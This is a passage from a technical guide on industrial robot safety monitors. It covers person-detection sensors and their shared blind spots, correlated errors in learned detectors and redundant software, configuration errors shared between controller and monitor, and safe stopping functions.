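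The buyer can also test the finished arm by timing the tool between two marks 500 mm apart. At an indicated 250 mm/s, the trip should take two seconds. If it takes one, the encoder is slipping or someone has entered the wrong gear ratio. The buyer has to repeat the test after repairs, and it can't rule out that a coupling will start to slip later.

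## Detecting people with sensors the task controller does not use

Correct joint angles let the monitor calculate where the arm is, but not whether anyone is near it. The example arm's limits have been fixed so far, but many builders want limits that let the arm move fast in an empty cell and make it slow down or stop when someone approaches. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists this arrangement, called speed and separation monitoring, among the collaborative modes that ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 define.

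Suppose the builder allows 1.75 m/s in an empty cell. The sensor and the monitor need 0.2 s to react, the arm needs another 0.3 s to stop, and a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s:

Person: 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.80 m

Arm before braking: 1.75 × 0.2 = 0.35 m

Arm while braking: 1.75 × 0.3 / 2 ≈ 0.26 m

The monitor must begin stopping the robot when the person is about 1.4 m from the tool, plus allowances for measurement errors and outstretched hands. It can do this only if a sensor detects the person.

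### One missed person

If the monitor detects people through the policy's own cameras, which seem the cheapest source, it can miss the same people the policy misses. Suppose a worker in dark overalls crouches in front of a dark machine, and the perception model outputs "no person". The policy takes the shortest path, straight past the worker, and the monitor permits full speed because it uses the same output. As with the shared encoder, one error affects both the policy and the monitor, but no hardware test can reveal this one because nothing has broken.

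Yang and colleagues describe a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner began to pull over instead of staying where it was. A monitor that relied on the same classification would probably have permitted the manoeuvre.

The monitor therefore needs its own sensors. According to *Sensor fusion for functional safety of autonomous mobile robots*, most autonomous mobile robots carry safety laser scanners and stop if a person enters the protective field, the area the scanner covers. Detecting people then doesn't depend on the task controller's policy, as long as the controller can't also choose the field.

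### What the sensors measure and what blinds them

The table compares five kinds of sensor. The ratings are typical of products on the market, so a builder has to check the certificate of the exact model.

| Sensor | How it detects a person | Usual highest rating | When it can miss someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety laser scanner | Times the echo of a rotating infrared beam | PL d | Very dark clothing, direct sunlight, anyone above or below the beam |
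| Light curtain | Registers when a person interrupts a row of light beams | PL e | A shiny surface reflects a beam around the person, or the person is already past the curtain |
| Radar | Receives millimetre waves reflected by the body and measures its movement | PL d | The person is almost motionless or behind metal |
| Time-of-flight camera | Lights the whole scene and times the returning light for each pixel | PL c, some systems PL d | Very dark clothing, direct sunlight, shiny surroundings |
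| Stereo camera | Compares two images taken from slightly different positions | PL d in a few systems | Darkness, glare, clothing without visible texture |

Optical sensors rely on reflected light, so they detect dark clothing only at shorter range. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports that the standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, tests person detection with cylinders that reflect only 2% to 6% of the light. A white wall might reflect 80%, forty times as much as the darkest cylinder. If the returned light weakens with the square of the distance, the detection range shrinks by a factor of √40, or about 6.3. A time-of-flight camera that can just detect the wall at 10 m would then detect the darkest cylinder only within 1.6 m, barely more than the 1.4 m the example arm needs.

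Shiny surfaces can make a person seem farther away. If light bounces off a polished door on its way to a person and the detour adds 0.6 m to the round trip, a sensor that measures only this light places the person 0.3 m too far back. A clear plastic screen can deflect a laser beam that hits it at a shallow angle, so the sensor receives no echo from the person behind it.

Sensors differ in how much sunlight they tolerate. *Ensuring the Safe Detection of Persons w/ 2D Lidar* (Nehrkorn and Glieden, 2019), written by two employees of the sensor maker SICK, gives an example specification with a solar radiation limit of 700 W/m² instead of the general environmental class's 1,120 W/m². Midday summer sun can reach about 1,000 W/m², so a sensor with this specification would not be suitable beside an open loading door. The same example requires field tests for fog, snow and ice.

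Some of these conditions only cause unnecessary stops. Dust in the air often produces false echoes that stop the arm, and a light curtain responds to any blocked beam as if a person had blocked it. *Safe object detection in AMRs* notes that manufacturers rate safety scanners by their probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) under ISO 13849-1. That figure covers faults in the device, so it doesn't show how a scanner performs in these conditions, such as when a black trouser leg reflects too little light.

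### Pairs that fail in the same conditions

IEC TS 62998-3, a 2023 specification on sensor technologies, lists scanners, light curtains, time-of-flight cameras and stereo cameras in the same two wavelength bands, visible light and near infrared, which together run from 380 nm to 3 µm. Radar uses waves of 2 to 33 mm, at least 600 times longer, so fog droplets and dark dye hardly affect it.

| Pair | Can blind both | Normally affects only one |
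|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner and time-of-flight camera | Sunlight, fog, very dark clothing | A person outside the scanner's plane |
| Laser scanner and stereo camera | Fog, low sun shining into both | Darkness affects the camera |
| Laser scanner and radar | A metal obstacle in front of the person | Sunlight and dark clothing affect the scanner, and stillness affects the radar |
| Stereo camera and radar | A metal obstacle in front of the person | Darkness and fog affect the camera, and stillness affects the radar |
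| Radar and passive infrared sensor | A person who stands still | Glass blocks the infrared sensor |

Both sensors in the last pair could miss a worker who stands still to read a display, although they seem very diverse because one uses reflected radio waves and the other uses body heat. Many radars detect people by their movement, and a passive infrared sensor responds only to changes in temperature.

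Sharing a blind condition can matter even if it is rare. Suppose two optical sensors each miss 0.1% of people in ordinary light and 20% when low sun shines into the cell, which happens 1% of the time. Each then misses 0.3% of people on average. Multiplying the averages suggests that both miss about 9 people in a million. The correct calculation treats the two conditions separately:

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.2² ≈ 4.0 × 10⁻⁴

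Both sensors fail to detect the same 400 people in a million, 45 times the estimated 9, even though the sensors fail independently in any given light. If the builder replaces one of them with a radar that misses 0.3% of people in any light, the number missed by both does fall to 9 in a million.

### Standards for single and combined sensors

IEC 61496 covers single sensors of well-known kinds. It sorts them into Types 2, 3 and 4, which usually correspond to PL c, d and e. The fourth edition of IEC 61496-3, the part on laser scanners, appeared in August 2025 and includes tests with interfering light, reflective backgrounds and light that arrives by several paths. According to IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 specification, the IEC 61496 series is based on typical indoor industrial conditions and test objects that represent parts of adults' bodies.

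IEC TS 62998-1 is for cases those product standards don't fully cover, such as new technologies, sensors that classify objects, and combinations of sensors. It addresses whether the sensor can detect the specified people in the specified conditions, which general standards such as ISO 13849-1 leave largely to the designer. A 2026 IEC draft, which the Slovenian standards institute lists as *Varnost strojev*, would turn the specification into a full standard and add requirements on security vulnerabilities and on models used in design. Voting on the draft closed in May 2026.

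The specification grades sensors in performance classes from A to F. Nehrkorn and Glieden show that class D corresponds to PL d and SIL 2. In their example for class B, one person approaches per hour, and the true distance must lie within the stated measuring uncertainty of 40 mm with a probability above 1 − 10⁻⁵. This allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous errors per hour, the upper limit for PL b. At the same approach rate, PL d would allow only one error in a million approaches.

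After combining sensors, the builder has to work out the detection capability, zones, environmental limits and response time again, then validate the whole system. The specification also sets a maximum performance class for two combined sensors, so a builder can't multiply two small probabilities and claim whatever level results.

IEC TR 62998-2, a collection of examples, includes a mail-delivery robot with three sensors. Such sensors are redundant only where their detection zones overlap. If one covers the left side and another the right, the robot has a wider view, but only one sensor can detect a person on the left.

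The readings must also come from the same moment. If one sensor's data is 100 ms older than the other's, a walking person appears in two places 160 mm apart. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) notes that parallel sensing typically requires extra computing and synchronisation.

### The same device, another principle or another viewpoint

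A second sensor can differ from the first only in its hardware, or also in its physical principle or position. Texas Instruments (2025), for instance, describes a radar sensor with two radar chips in one product. If one chip breaks, the other can still work, but both transmit from the same place at similar wavelengths.

Using a different sensing principle doesn't help if the same object blocks both sensors. Suppose the example arm's builder mounts a laser scanner and a radar on one post, and someone parks a sheet-metal trolley, 1.2 m wide, 2 m from the post. One metre behind the trolley, the hidden strip is 1.8 m wide, and a worker is crouching there, 0.8 m from the arm's path. The metal blocks the infrared beam and reflects the radar waves, so neither sensor detects the worker and the arm moves at 1.75 m/s. When the worker stands up and steps out, the monitor needs 1.4 m to stop the arm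 in time, but only 0.8 m is available.

A second scanner of the same model on the opposite wall would have detected the worker.

| Second sensor | Helps against | Doesn't help against |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same post | A broken laser or receiver | Dark clothing, fog, the trolley |
| Radar, same post | Dark clothing and fog as well | The trolley |
| Same model, opposite wall | A broken scanner, the trolley | Dark clothing, fog |
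| Radar, opposite wall | All of these | A motionless person behind the trolley, whom only the radar could detect |

Two identical devices can also interfere with each other. IEC 61496-3 describes interference tests for pairs of identical three-dimensional sensors placed either facing each other or side by side.

The policy can block the monitor's view of a worker by setting down a crate in front of the scanner or holding a large panel between the sensor and the worker. This cascading failure spreads through the robot's physical surroundings, so separating the computers and networks doesn't prevent it. The cautious remedy is for the monitor to treat any space hidden from its sensors as occupied if it is large enough for a person.

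Builders rarely calculate these hidden spaces. *Perirobot space representation for HRI* (2023) says that, in practice, safety evaluation relies on experience and general guidelines. It proposes modelling the space around the robot, including the areas hidden from each sensor, and uses the model to choose sensor positions in four scenes. If the robot handles large objects, the builder would have to include them in the model.

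### Whether separately trained models make the same mistakes

A builder might run a second neural network on the same or similar images instead of adding a second sensor. The benefit depends on how often both networks miss the same person. Suppose each network misses 500 people in 10,000 test images with one person each. If their errors were independent, about 25 people would be missed by both. If 400 people are missed by both, adding the second network reduces the number of missed people only from 500 to 400.

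Overall agreement can disguise this. These two detectors agree on 98% of the images, but two independent detectors with the same accuracy would already agree on 90.5%. A common measure, kappa, therefore expresses the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (0.98 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.79

Few public measurements exist for pairs of person detectors on robots, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) used real-world data to simulate three situations in which several models make errors at once. The combined risk was substantial, particularly when the models shared similar algorithms, training datasets or foundation models (large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks). The researchers work for insurers, which have to pay if many insured systems fail together.

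*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) applied a refined version of kappa to language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. This held across the individual categories of both datasets. Harder questions explained little of the effect, and a preliminary analysis suggested that using a different network architecture may not be enough to remove it. Person detectors may behave differently, but the finding is a reason not to assume that better detectors are also more independent of each other.

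*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) examined how correlated errors affect a robot's estimate of its surroundings. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to interpret scenes and added a random disturbance that corrupted several perceived features together. When the software kept only the most probable state of the scene, that state was correct in as few as 3.8% of cases under heavy corruption. When it kept a set of states with a combined probability of 90%, calculated as though the errors were independent, the set contained the true state in 84% to 98% of cases. The researchers imposed the correlation, so the experiment does not measure how common it is. A monitor could use the same idea by slowing the arm if any state in the set includes a nearby person, but even at 98% the set would miss the true state in 2% of cases, far more often than one in a million.

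### How shared data and encoders correlate errors

Two networks trained on the same images are affected by the same gaps in the data. If the images show thousands of standing workers and almost none lying down, both networks may miss someone who has fallen. Both also learn from the same labelling errors, so if the annotators skipped half-hidden workers, both learn to treat such workers as background.

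A shared pretrained encoder creates a stronger link. An encoder is a network that converts an image x into a list of numbers, f(x), from which smaller networks calculate their own outputs. The policy might use one such network, p, to choose movements, and the monitor another, m, to detect people. If the encoder produces the same numbers for a crouching worker and a black rubbish bag, then:

f(worker) = f(bag), so p(f(worker)) = p(f(bag)) and m(f(worker)) = m(f(bag))

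More training cannot enable m to distinguish the two images, because the encoder has already removed the difference between them. In practice, the encoder's outputs for the two images are more likely to be very similar than identical, so distinguishing them is difficult rather than impossible. Running m on a separate certified computer does not help if that computer uses a copy of the same encoder.

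*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes a more careful design for an orchard vehicle. Cameras and lidar have independent channels, several algorithms process each sensor's data, and a safety controller rated PL e compares the results. The vehicle could stop if one channel detects a person within 4 m but another finds no high-visibility vest. The paper also suggests using different software frameworks for different neural networks, which protects against a bug in one framework but not against gaps in shared training images. The controller's PL e rating doesn't extend to the networks that supply its inputs.

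### A learned monitor as an additional layer

A learned monitor can detect hazards that a scanner can't, such as a hand resting on a fixture the arm is about to touch. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that such monitors can prevent accidents. It tested a simulated car in 54 scenarios, all of which ended safely when perception was perfect. With a learned perception module, only 9 ended safely, and in the other 45 the car collided with something or left its lane. A correction program, based on a model of the module's typical errors, made 33 of those 45 safe and kept the original 9 safe.

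In the other 12 scenarios, the module made errors outside the range the model had derived from data. The correction therefore failed when perception was wrong in a way its developers hadn't recorded, which is when an independent monitor matters most. Missing 12 of 45 dangerous situations is an excellent result for an extra layer of protection, but it is far too many for a PL d function. At one dangerous situation an hour, the correction would leave about 0.27 accidents per hour, against a limit of 10⁻⁶.

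The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* multiplies together small pieces of evidence that the robot's learned safety function no longer fits its movements. It raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm per episode. This statistical guarantee limits false alarms, but not missed or late ones. With an α of 5%, the product must reach 20, which takes 32 steps if each step multiplies it by 1.1. At 50 ms per step, an arm moving at 1.75 m/s would travel 2.8 m before the alarm.

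The sensor standards do not rule out machine learning altogether, and IEC TS 62998-3 includes a flowchart for algorithms based on training data. The difficulty is gathering enough evidence that a learned detector is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one person in a million, a builder needs about three million representative approaches without a miss. Counting video frames instead of approaches would inflate the total, because a detector that misses a person in one frame will often miss the same person in the next. The builder would also have to show how often the detector and the policy's perception fail together.

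A builder can still use a learned monitor if it can only add stops or lower the speed limit. The certified sensors must then meet the whole requirement without it. On the example arm, the scanner's field must extend the full 1.4 m plus allowances, even if the learned monitor usually detects people at 4 m. If a builder shortens the field because the cameras have worked well for a year, or lets the learned monitor mute the scanner as in NVIDIA's forklift example, the builder is relying on the learned monitor as a safety function and needs the evidence required for one.

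## Shared models, settings and design errors

A monitor can have its own computer, encoders and laser scanner and still fail together with the task controller, because both rely on the same facts about the arm and its surroundings, such as each joint's zero position, the tool's dimensions and the location of the forbidden zone. Engineers often measure these once and enter the same values in both systems. If a value is wrong, every self-test still passes and the monitor's two channels still agree, because no component has failed.

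### A joint zero that is 2 degrees off

A zero offset is the number that converts an encoder's reading into the joint's real angle. Suppose a technician replaces the base motor and sets its zero against the wrong mark, so that both computers calculate an angle 2 degrees away from the true one. If the outstretched arm holds a 0.5 m rod, the rod's far end is 1.5 m from the base axis, and both computers misplace it by:

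2 × 1.5 m × sin 1° ≈ 52 mm

The speed limit still works, because a constant offset doesn't change how fast the base joint turns, but the forbidden zone is now 52 mm out of place at that distance. Comparing the encoders on either side of the gearbox doesn't reveal the offset if the technician set both zeros with the arm in the same wrong position.

### A gripper missing from both tool definitions

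Suppose someone fits a gripper 300 mm long, but both tool definitions still end at the flange, the plate where the tool attaches. With the arm stretched out, the flange is 1 m from the base joint's axis and the gripper's tip is 1.3 m from it. When the base joint turns, the tip moves at 325 mm/s while both computers calculate 250 mm/s.

Wrist movements make the error worse. If the flange is 0.1 m from a wrist joint that turns at 90 degrees per second, the speeds are:

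Flange: 1.57 × 0.1 m ≈ 157 mm/s

Tip: 1.57 × 0.4 m ≈ 628 mm/s

The monitor permits the movement, although the tip is travelling at two and a half times the limit. The tip can also extend up to 300 mm into the forbidden zone without the monitor detecting it.

If the tool definition omits the gripper's length, someone running a conventional program would probably notice on the first day, because the gripper would hit the table or miss every part by 300 mm. A learned policy that watches the gripper through a camera may correct for the missing length and work normally, so good performance is not evidence that the tool definition is right.

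### A zone in the wrong coordinate frame

The coordinates of a zone depend on a frame, which fixes the origin and the directions of the axes. Suppose the loading area begins 700 mm from the robot's base. An engineer enters 700 mm, but the software measures from the corner of a workbench that is 200 mm closer to the worker than the base is. The monitor's zone then begins 900 mm from the base, and the tool can reach 200 mm into the loading area. If the axes are also turned by 90 degrees, the zone may cover a wall instead of the loading area.

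Moving a robot can cause the same error even if no one changes a setting. In a manual for its FlexMT machine-tending cell, ABB (2014) makes the integrator responsible for changing and validating the safety configuration when the robot uses the alternate mounting position.

The task controller may copy an error from the monitor's configuration. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025) describes an assistant that reads this configuration, slows the robot for speed-limited zones and stops it before forbidden ones. This prevents unnecessary safety stops, but if a zone is in the wrong place, the assistant uses the same wrong boundary. ABB states that the assistant is not a safety function and lets engineers switch it off for validation. Otherwise the assistant could stop the arm at the boundary before the monitor had to act, and the test would not show whether the monitor works.

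### Getting the right values into the safety controller

Engineers usually set a monitor's limits from an ordinary PC. SEW-Eurodrive's *Test concept and test procedure* does not assume that the PC or its configuration program is free of faults. The engineer therefore has to identify the safety device and enter its key ID, the program checks the entries for plausibility, and an acceptance report completes the procedure.

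For the example arm, a careful procedure would be:

1. One engineer measures the tool and the zone and enters the values.
2. The safety controller stores them and sends back the values in its own memory.
3. A second person compares those values with separate measurements and confirms them.
4. The engineer locks the configuration and records its checksum.

The values in step 2 must come from the safety controller. If the PC displays 300 mm but sends 30 mm, a confirmation screen that repeats the PC's entry still shows 300 mm. In step 3, the second person needs to measure the gripper, because two people who copy the same wrong drawing will record the same wrong value.

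The checksum shows whether the configuration has changed since validation. ABB's *How to verify the SVT checklist* lets engineers skip the manual checks of a safety project only if its data checksum matches the previously validated one. ABB's *checklist safety application program* ties functional tests of device parameters to a particular checksum. But a configuration with the wrong tool length still produces a valid checksum, so the first validation has to establish that the values are correct.

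| Error | Checksum | Comparison with values read back | Measurement on the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored limit changes after validation | Detects it | Detects it if someone repeats the comparison | Detects it if someone repeats the test |
| The PC sends 30 mm instead of 300 mm | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| The drawing gives the wrong tool length | Misses it | Misses it unless someone measures the tool | Detects it |
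| Someone fits a longer gripper after validation | Misses it | Misses it unless someone measures the new tool | Detects it if someone repeats the test |

Malicious access to a shared network or engineering tool can also compromise both the motion monitor and the task controller. Universal Robots notes that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires a security assessment that covers access to configuration data.

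### Checking against something physical

A physical reference can reveal an error that both computers share. In ABB's hardware synchronization, the robot moves to a stored position and activates a switch there. The safety controller calculates the arm's position from the motor angles, gear ratios and its own revolution counters, and accepts the result if it is within half a motor revolution of the stored position.

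That tolerance is suitable for finding a miscounted revolution but coarse for a zero offset. With the example arm's 100:1 gearbox, half a motor revolution is 1.8 degrees at the joint, or 47 mm at a distance of 1.5 m. The check would barely detect the 2-degree error and would miss an error of 1.5 degrees. It would also miss the 2-degree error if the engineer had stored the reference position after the technician set the wrong zero.

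A finer check is to touch a fixed point with the tool and compare the calculated position with one measured from the robot's base. The measurement is necessary because an error in the base joint rotates every calculated position by the same 2 degrees. Touching the point from several arm poses would then give results that agree with each other but are all wrong.

The final validation tests the limits themselves. To test the zone, the engineer disables any planning assistant, marks the real boundary on the floor or table and drives the longest tool towards it. ABB notes that braking starts only after the robot has violated the zone, so the tool will stop some distance past the boundary. The engineer runs the first test slowly to distinguish this overrun from configuration errors. If the monitor reacts within 100 ms, a tool moving at 20 mm/s travels only 2 mm in that time, so a stop 52 mm past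 the boundary almost certainly means a wrong setting. A second test at full speed measures the overrun.

To test the speed limit, the engineer measures the speed of the real tip during both base and wrist movements. In the gripper example, testing the base joint alone would show an excess of 30%, while testing the wrist would show more than 150%. ABB requires such verification for every installed robot, even if the model is supported, because mechanical deviations can make position measurements wrong.

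### When the task controller can change the limits

Many monitors have more than one set of limits. If the task controller chooses which set applies, it can weaken the monitor without changing a stored value. For safety, an uncertified signal may tighten a limit, but it may relax one only if a safety-rated condition confirms that this is safe.

| Choice | What a wrong choice can do | Safety-rated condition for relaxing the limit |
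|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | Manual mode on ABB's controller mutes stops from other supervision functions | A two-channel mode switch and an enabling device that a person holds |
| Active tool | The monitor calculates with a short tool while the arm carries a long one | Coded two-channel contacts that identify the attached tool |
| Scanner field | The scanner covers too small an area for the arm's speed | The monitor measures a low speed and enforces it for as long as the small field is active |
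| Muting, which temporarily suspends a protective device | A light curtain ignores a person | Separate sensors recognise a pallet, and a timer ends the muting |

Universal Robots' arms switch between a normal and a reduced set of limits through a two-channel safety input. According to the company's FAQ, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires safety-rated switching between automatic and manual mode.

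The condition must keep applying after the scanner field is switched. With the same reaction and stopping times, the example arm needs a field of about 1.4 m at 1.75 m/s but only about 0.9 m at 250 mm/s. If the policy selects the smaller field and then accelerates to full speed, an approaching person will be half a metre too close when the monitor detects them, and a single speed measurement at the moment of switching would not prevent this.

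ABB applies a similar condition when a robot has to push against something. The monitor can then tolerate a larger difference between the commanded and measured positions, but only while both are inside a configured range or zone. ABB warns that people must not enter that area.

### Testing the rule on a tool change

Suppose the arm swaps its 300 mm gripper for a 50 mm one, and the policy's program reports the change. If the monitor accepts the report without checking it, a software error can make the monitor use the short length while the long gripper is still attached. The rule forbids accepting the report unchecked because the report relaxes the limits.

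The rule doesn't cover the opposite exchange. If the arm picks up the long gripper and the program doesn't report the change, no signal has relaxed a limit, but the monitor is still calculating with the short gripper. The monitor therefore can't keep the old tool as its default, and whenever the tool contacts open, it has to calculate as though any of the tools could be attached.

Assuming the longest tool isn't always cautious enough. Suppose a wrist joint moves sideways at 350 mm/s while it turns at 1 radian per second in the direction that swings the tool backwards. With the flange 0.1 m from the joint, the tip of the short gripper is 0.15 m away and that of the long one 0.4 m:

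Long gripper: 350 − 400 = −50 mm/s, a speed of 50 mm/s

Short gripper: 350 − 150 = 200 mm/s

At a sideways speed of 450 mm/s, the long gripper's tip would again move at 50 mm/s, but the short gripper's tip would move at 300 mm/s and exceed the limit. The monitor should therefore calculate the speed and position for every tool that could be attached and use the worst result. Once the contacts identify one tool, the monitor can ignore the others.

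ABB's top software version supports up to 16 tools and requires a safe fieldbus (a network with safety-rated messages) to supervise the selection. Even so, the contacts identify only which tool is attached, so someone still has to measure the length stored for that tool.

ABB lets the robot's ordinary program select the weight of a gripped part, then checks the selection physically. The program selects a payload inside a designated zone and performs a short test movement. The safety controller compares the joint torques with those its model predicts for each configured payload. If only the selected payload fits, the controller accepts it. If several fit, it accepts the selection only when their masses are close enough. ABB warns that an outside force during the test movement can make the result wrong, and that the function can't detect a part dropped outside the zone. The check is also of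 little use for verifying length, since a short heavy gripper and a long light one can need similar torques.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Careful validation may find a wrong setting, but a programming error can stay hidden until a rare combination of joint angles occurs. One defence is to have separate teams write the software for the monitor's two channels, in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

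Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope is too optimistic. They imagined a large population of programmers working from one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of their programs that fail on it. A program picked at random therefore fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ(x) over all inputs in normal use.

Now pick two programs separately. On a given input, both fail with probability θ(x)², because the choice of one doesn't affect the choice of the other. Averaging over the inputs gives:

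P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second, the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is implausible for real software.

Suppose 99% of inputs are easy and no program fails on them, while 10% of programs fail on the other 1%. A single program then fails on one input in a thousand. Independence would predict a joint failure on one input in a million, but the real figure is:

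0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴

That is a hundred times higher, although the teams never spoke to each other. The same calculation applies to the sensors that low sun blinded in the earlier example. The formula gives an average over all possible pairs of programs, so two particular programs may do better than this average and might even fail on entirely different inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on systems that take a majority vote. With a distribution of difficulty they considered plausible, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the system's failure probability below 10⁻⁹, but under their model it took seventeen. They had no measurements of θ, so these figures are illustrative.

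### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes an experiment that Knight and Leveson reported in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs.

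The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average failure probability was 0.0007, and the highest was 0.009. But they failed together more often than chance would explain, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level. Some joint failures came from mistakes that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

Redundancy still helped, since groups of three versions had an average failure rate of 0.00004, about 17 times lower than that of single versions. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have been at most about 0.0000015, so the actual rate was at least 27 times higher.

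Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programming process had been casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. The critics also cited experiments with different results, but Knight and Leveson found no evidence that these had tested for independence. A NASA study with 20 versions from four universities did test for independence and also rejected it. Its development method was close to the critics' own.

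A more important objection for robots is one critic's argument that a voting system gives a wrong result only when several versions produce similar wrong answers. Knight and Leveson counted any simultaneous failure of a majority, which is reasonable for a system that must keep working. A robot arm can stop, so two different wrong speeds do no harm as long as the channels compare the speeds themselves and not just their final decisions.

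In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test software. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Joint failures occurred even between programs in different languages or from different coding tools, and many came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, so diversity helped here too, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently.

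An ambiguous specification could easily affect the example monitor. If the specification limits the speed of "the tool" to 250 mm/s, both teams may check only the tool centre point, while the corner of a wide workpiece moves faster. A third team would probably make the same mistake. Clarifying the wording would prevent it in every version.

Shared tests can also make versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that neither tests nor subjective arguments can justify assuming independence at very low failure rates.

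### A simple monitor beside a learned policy

The policy and the monitor are much less alike than two versions of one program. They don't share a specification, and the policy works from images that the monitor never receives. Their difficult situations should therefore differ. If θ_P(x) is the chance that the policy breaks a limit in situation x, and θ_M(x) the chance that the monitor misses the violation, the same reasoning gives:

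P(unstopped violation) = E[θ_P] × E[θ_M] + Cov(θ_P, θ_M)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the monitor and the policy tend to fail in the same situations, zero if their failures are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be reliable where the other is weak. A strange shadow may cause the policy to make errors but does not affect a speed calculated from joint angles. An error in handling angles near 180 degrees might cause the monitor to fail without making the policy more likely to move the robot too fast.

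This is better evidence for separation than having different people write the two programs. A simple monitor's design may also contain no errors at all, and Littlewood and Rushby use that possibility to avoid estimating the overlap. For a short speed check, the builder may gain more from specifying one program precisely and verifying it thoroughly than from paying for a second version.

Shared settings can cancel much of this advantage. Suppose the policy normally breaks the speed limit in 1% of movements, and the monitor misses violations only when the long gripper is missing from both tool definitions, which happens in one movement in 10,000. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of one unstopped violation per million movements. But in the movements where the gripper is missing, the motion controller uses the same short tool to limit its own speed, so the tip may go too fast in half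 of them. The real figure is then 50 per million. Measuring the gripper would reduce it, but a better policy or a second version of the monitor's software would not.

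## Stopping the robot without relying on the task controller

After detecting a violation, the monitor still has to stop the arm. Braking with the motors is the gentlest method, but it depends on the drive and the motion software, which may have caused the violation. IEC 61800-5-2, the drive standard, defines stopping functions that rely on those components to different degrees. Safe torque off (STO) removes torque immediately. Safe stop 1 (SS1) lets the drive slow the motor before torque is removed, and safe stop 2 (SS2) lets the drive slow the motor and then hold it in place under supervision.

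### Removing torque at once

Suppose the tool of the example arm is moving horizontally at 1 m/s when the monitor detects a violation. A stop with STO and brakes has four steps:

1. The monitor withdraws its permission to move. At least one of its two channels must work.
2. The STO circuit blocks the switching signals to the drive's power transistors. One of the circuit's two shut-off paths must work.
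3. The brake coils lose their current and springs press the brakes closed. The switch that feeds the coils must open, and the springs must be intact.
4. Friction brings the joints to rest. The brake linings must grip, and if the brakes sit on the motor shafts, the gearboxes must hold.

The policy, the motion controller and the drive's ordinary software have no part in this stop. If the brakes take 100 ms to close and then slow the tool at 5 m/s², the tool travels:

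1 × 0.1 + 1² / (2 × 5) = 0.2 m

Even with STO active, a permanent-magnet motor can jump by up to half an electrical revolution if two power transistors short-circuit. With five pole pairs and a 100:1 gearbox, that moves the joint by up to 0.36 degrees, or 6 mm at full reach.

### Slowing down before removing torque

In an SS1 stop, the motor does most of the braking:

1. The monitor requests a stop and starts a timer. Its clock must work.
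2. The motion controller plans the deceleration and the drive carries it out. The motion software, drive, encoder and motor must all work.
3. The monitor waits for the allowed time to pass, or also checks that the speed falls as planned. Checking the speed requires a correct encoder signal as well as the clock.
4. The monitor activates STO and the brakes, which need the same parts as in an immediate stop.

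Step 2 relies on the task controller, so the builder has to calculate the stopping distance as though that step fails. This distance depends heavily on what the monitor does in step 3. With an allowance of 0.5 s, normal braking from 1 m/s takes 1 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 m. If the drive does not respond to the request and keeps its speed, a monitor that checks only the elapsed time lets the tool travel 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 m before it removes torque.

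A ramp monitor compares the tool's speed with a falling limit. Suppose the tool is moving at 1 m/s and the limit starts at 1.1 m/s, which leaves a tolerance of 0.1 m/s, then falls by 2 m/s every second. If the tool doesn't slow down, it exceeds the limit after 50 ms. If the monitor takes another 10 ms to react, the tool travels 60 mm before the monitor removes torque. The table adds the distance the tool travels while the brakes close and grip.

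| What the drive does | Version of SS1 | Travel before torque removal | Travel afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes normally | Either | 250 mm | 0 mm | 250 mm |
| Brakes half as hard | Timed | 375 mm | 75 mm | 450 mm |
| Brakes half as hard | Ramp-monitored | 104 mm | 168 mm | 272 mm |
| Keeps its speed | Timed | 500 mm | 200 mm | 700 mm |
| Keeps its speed | Ramp-monitored | 60 mm | 200 mm | 260 mm |

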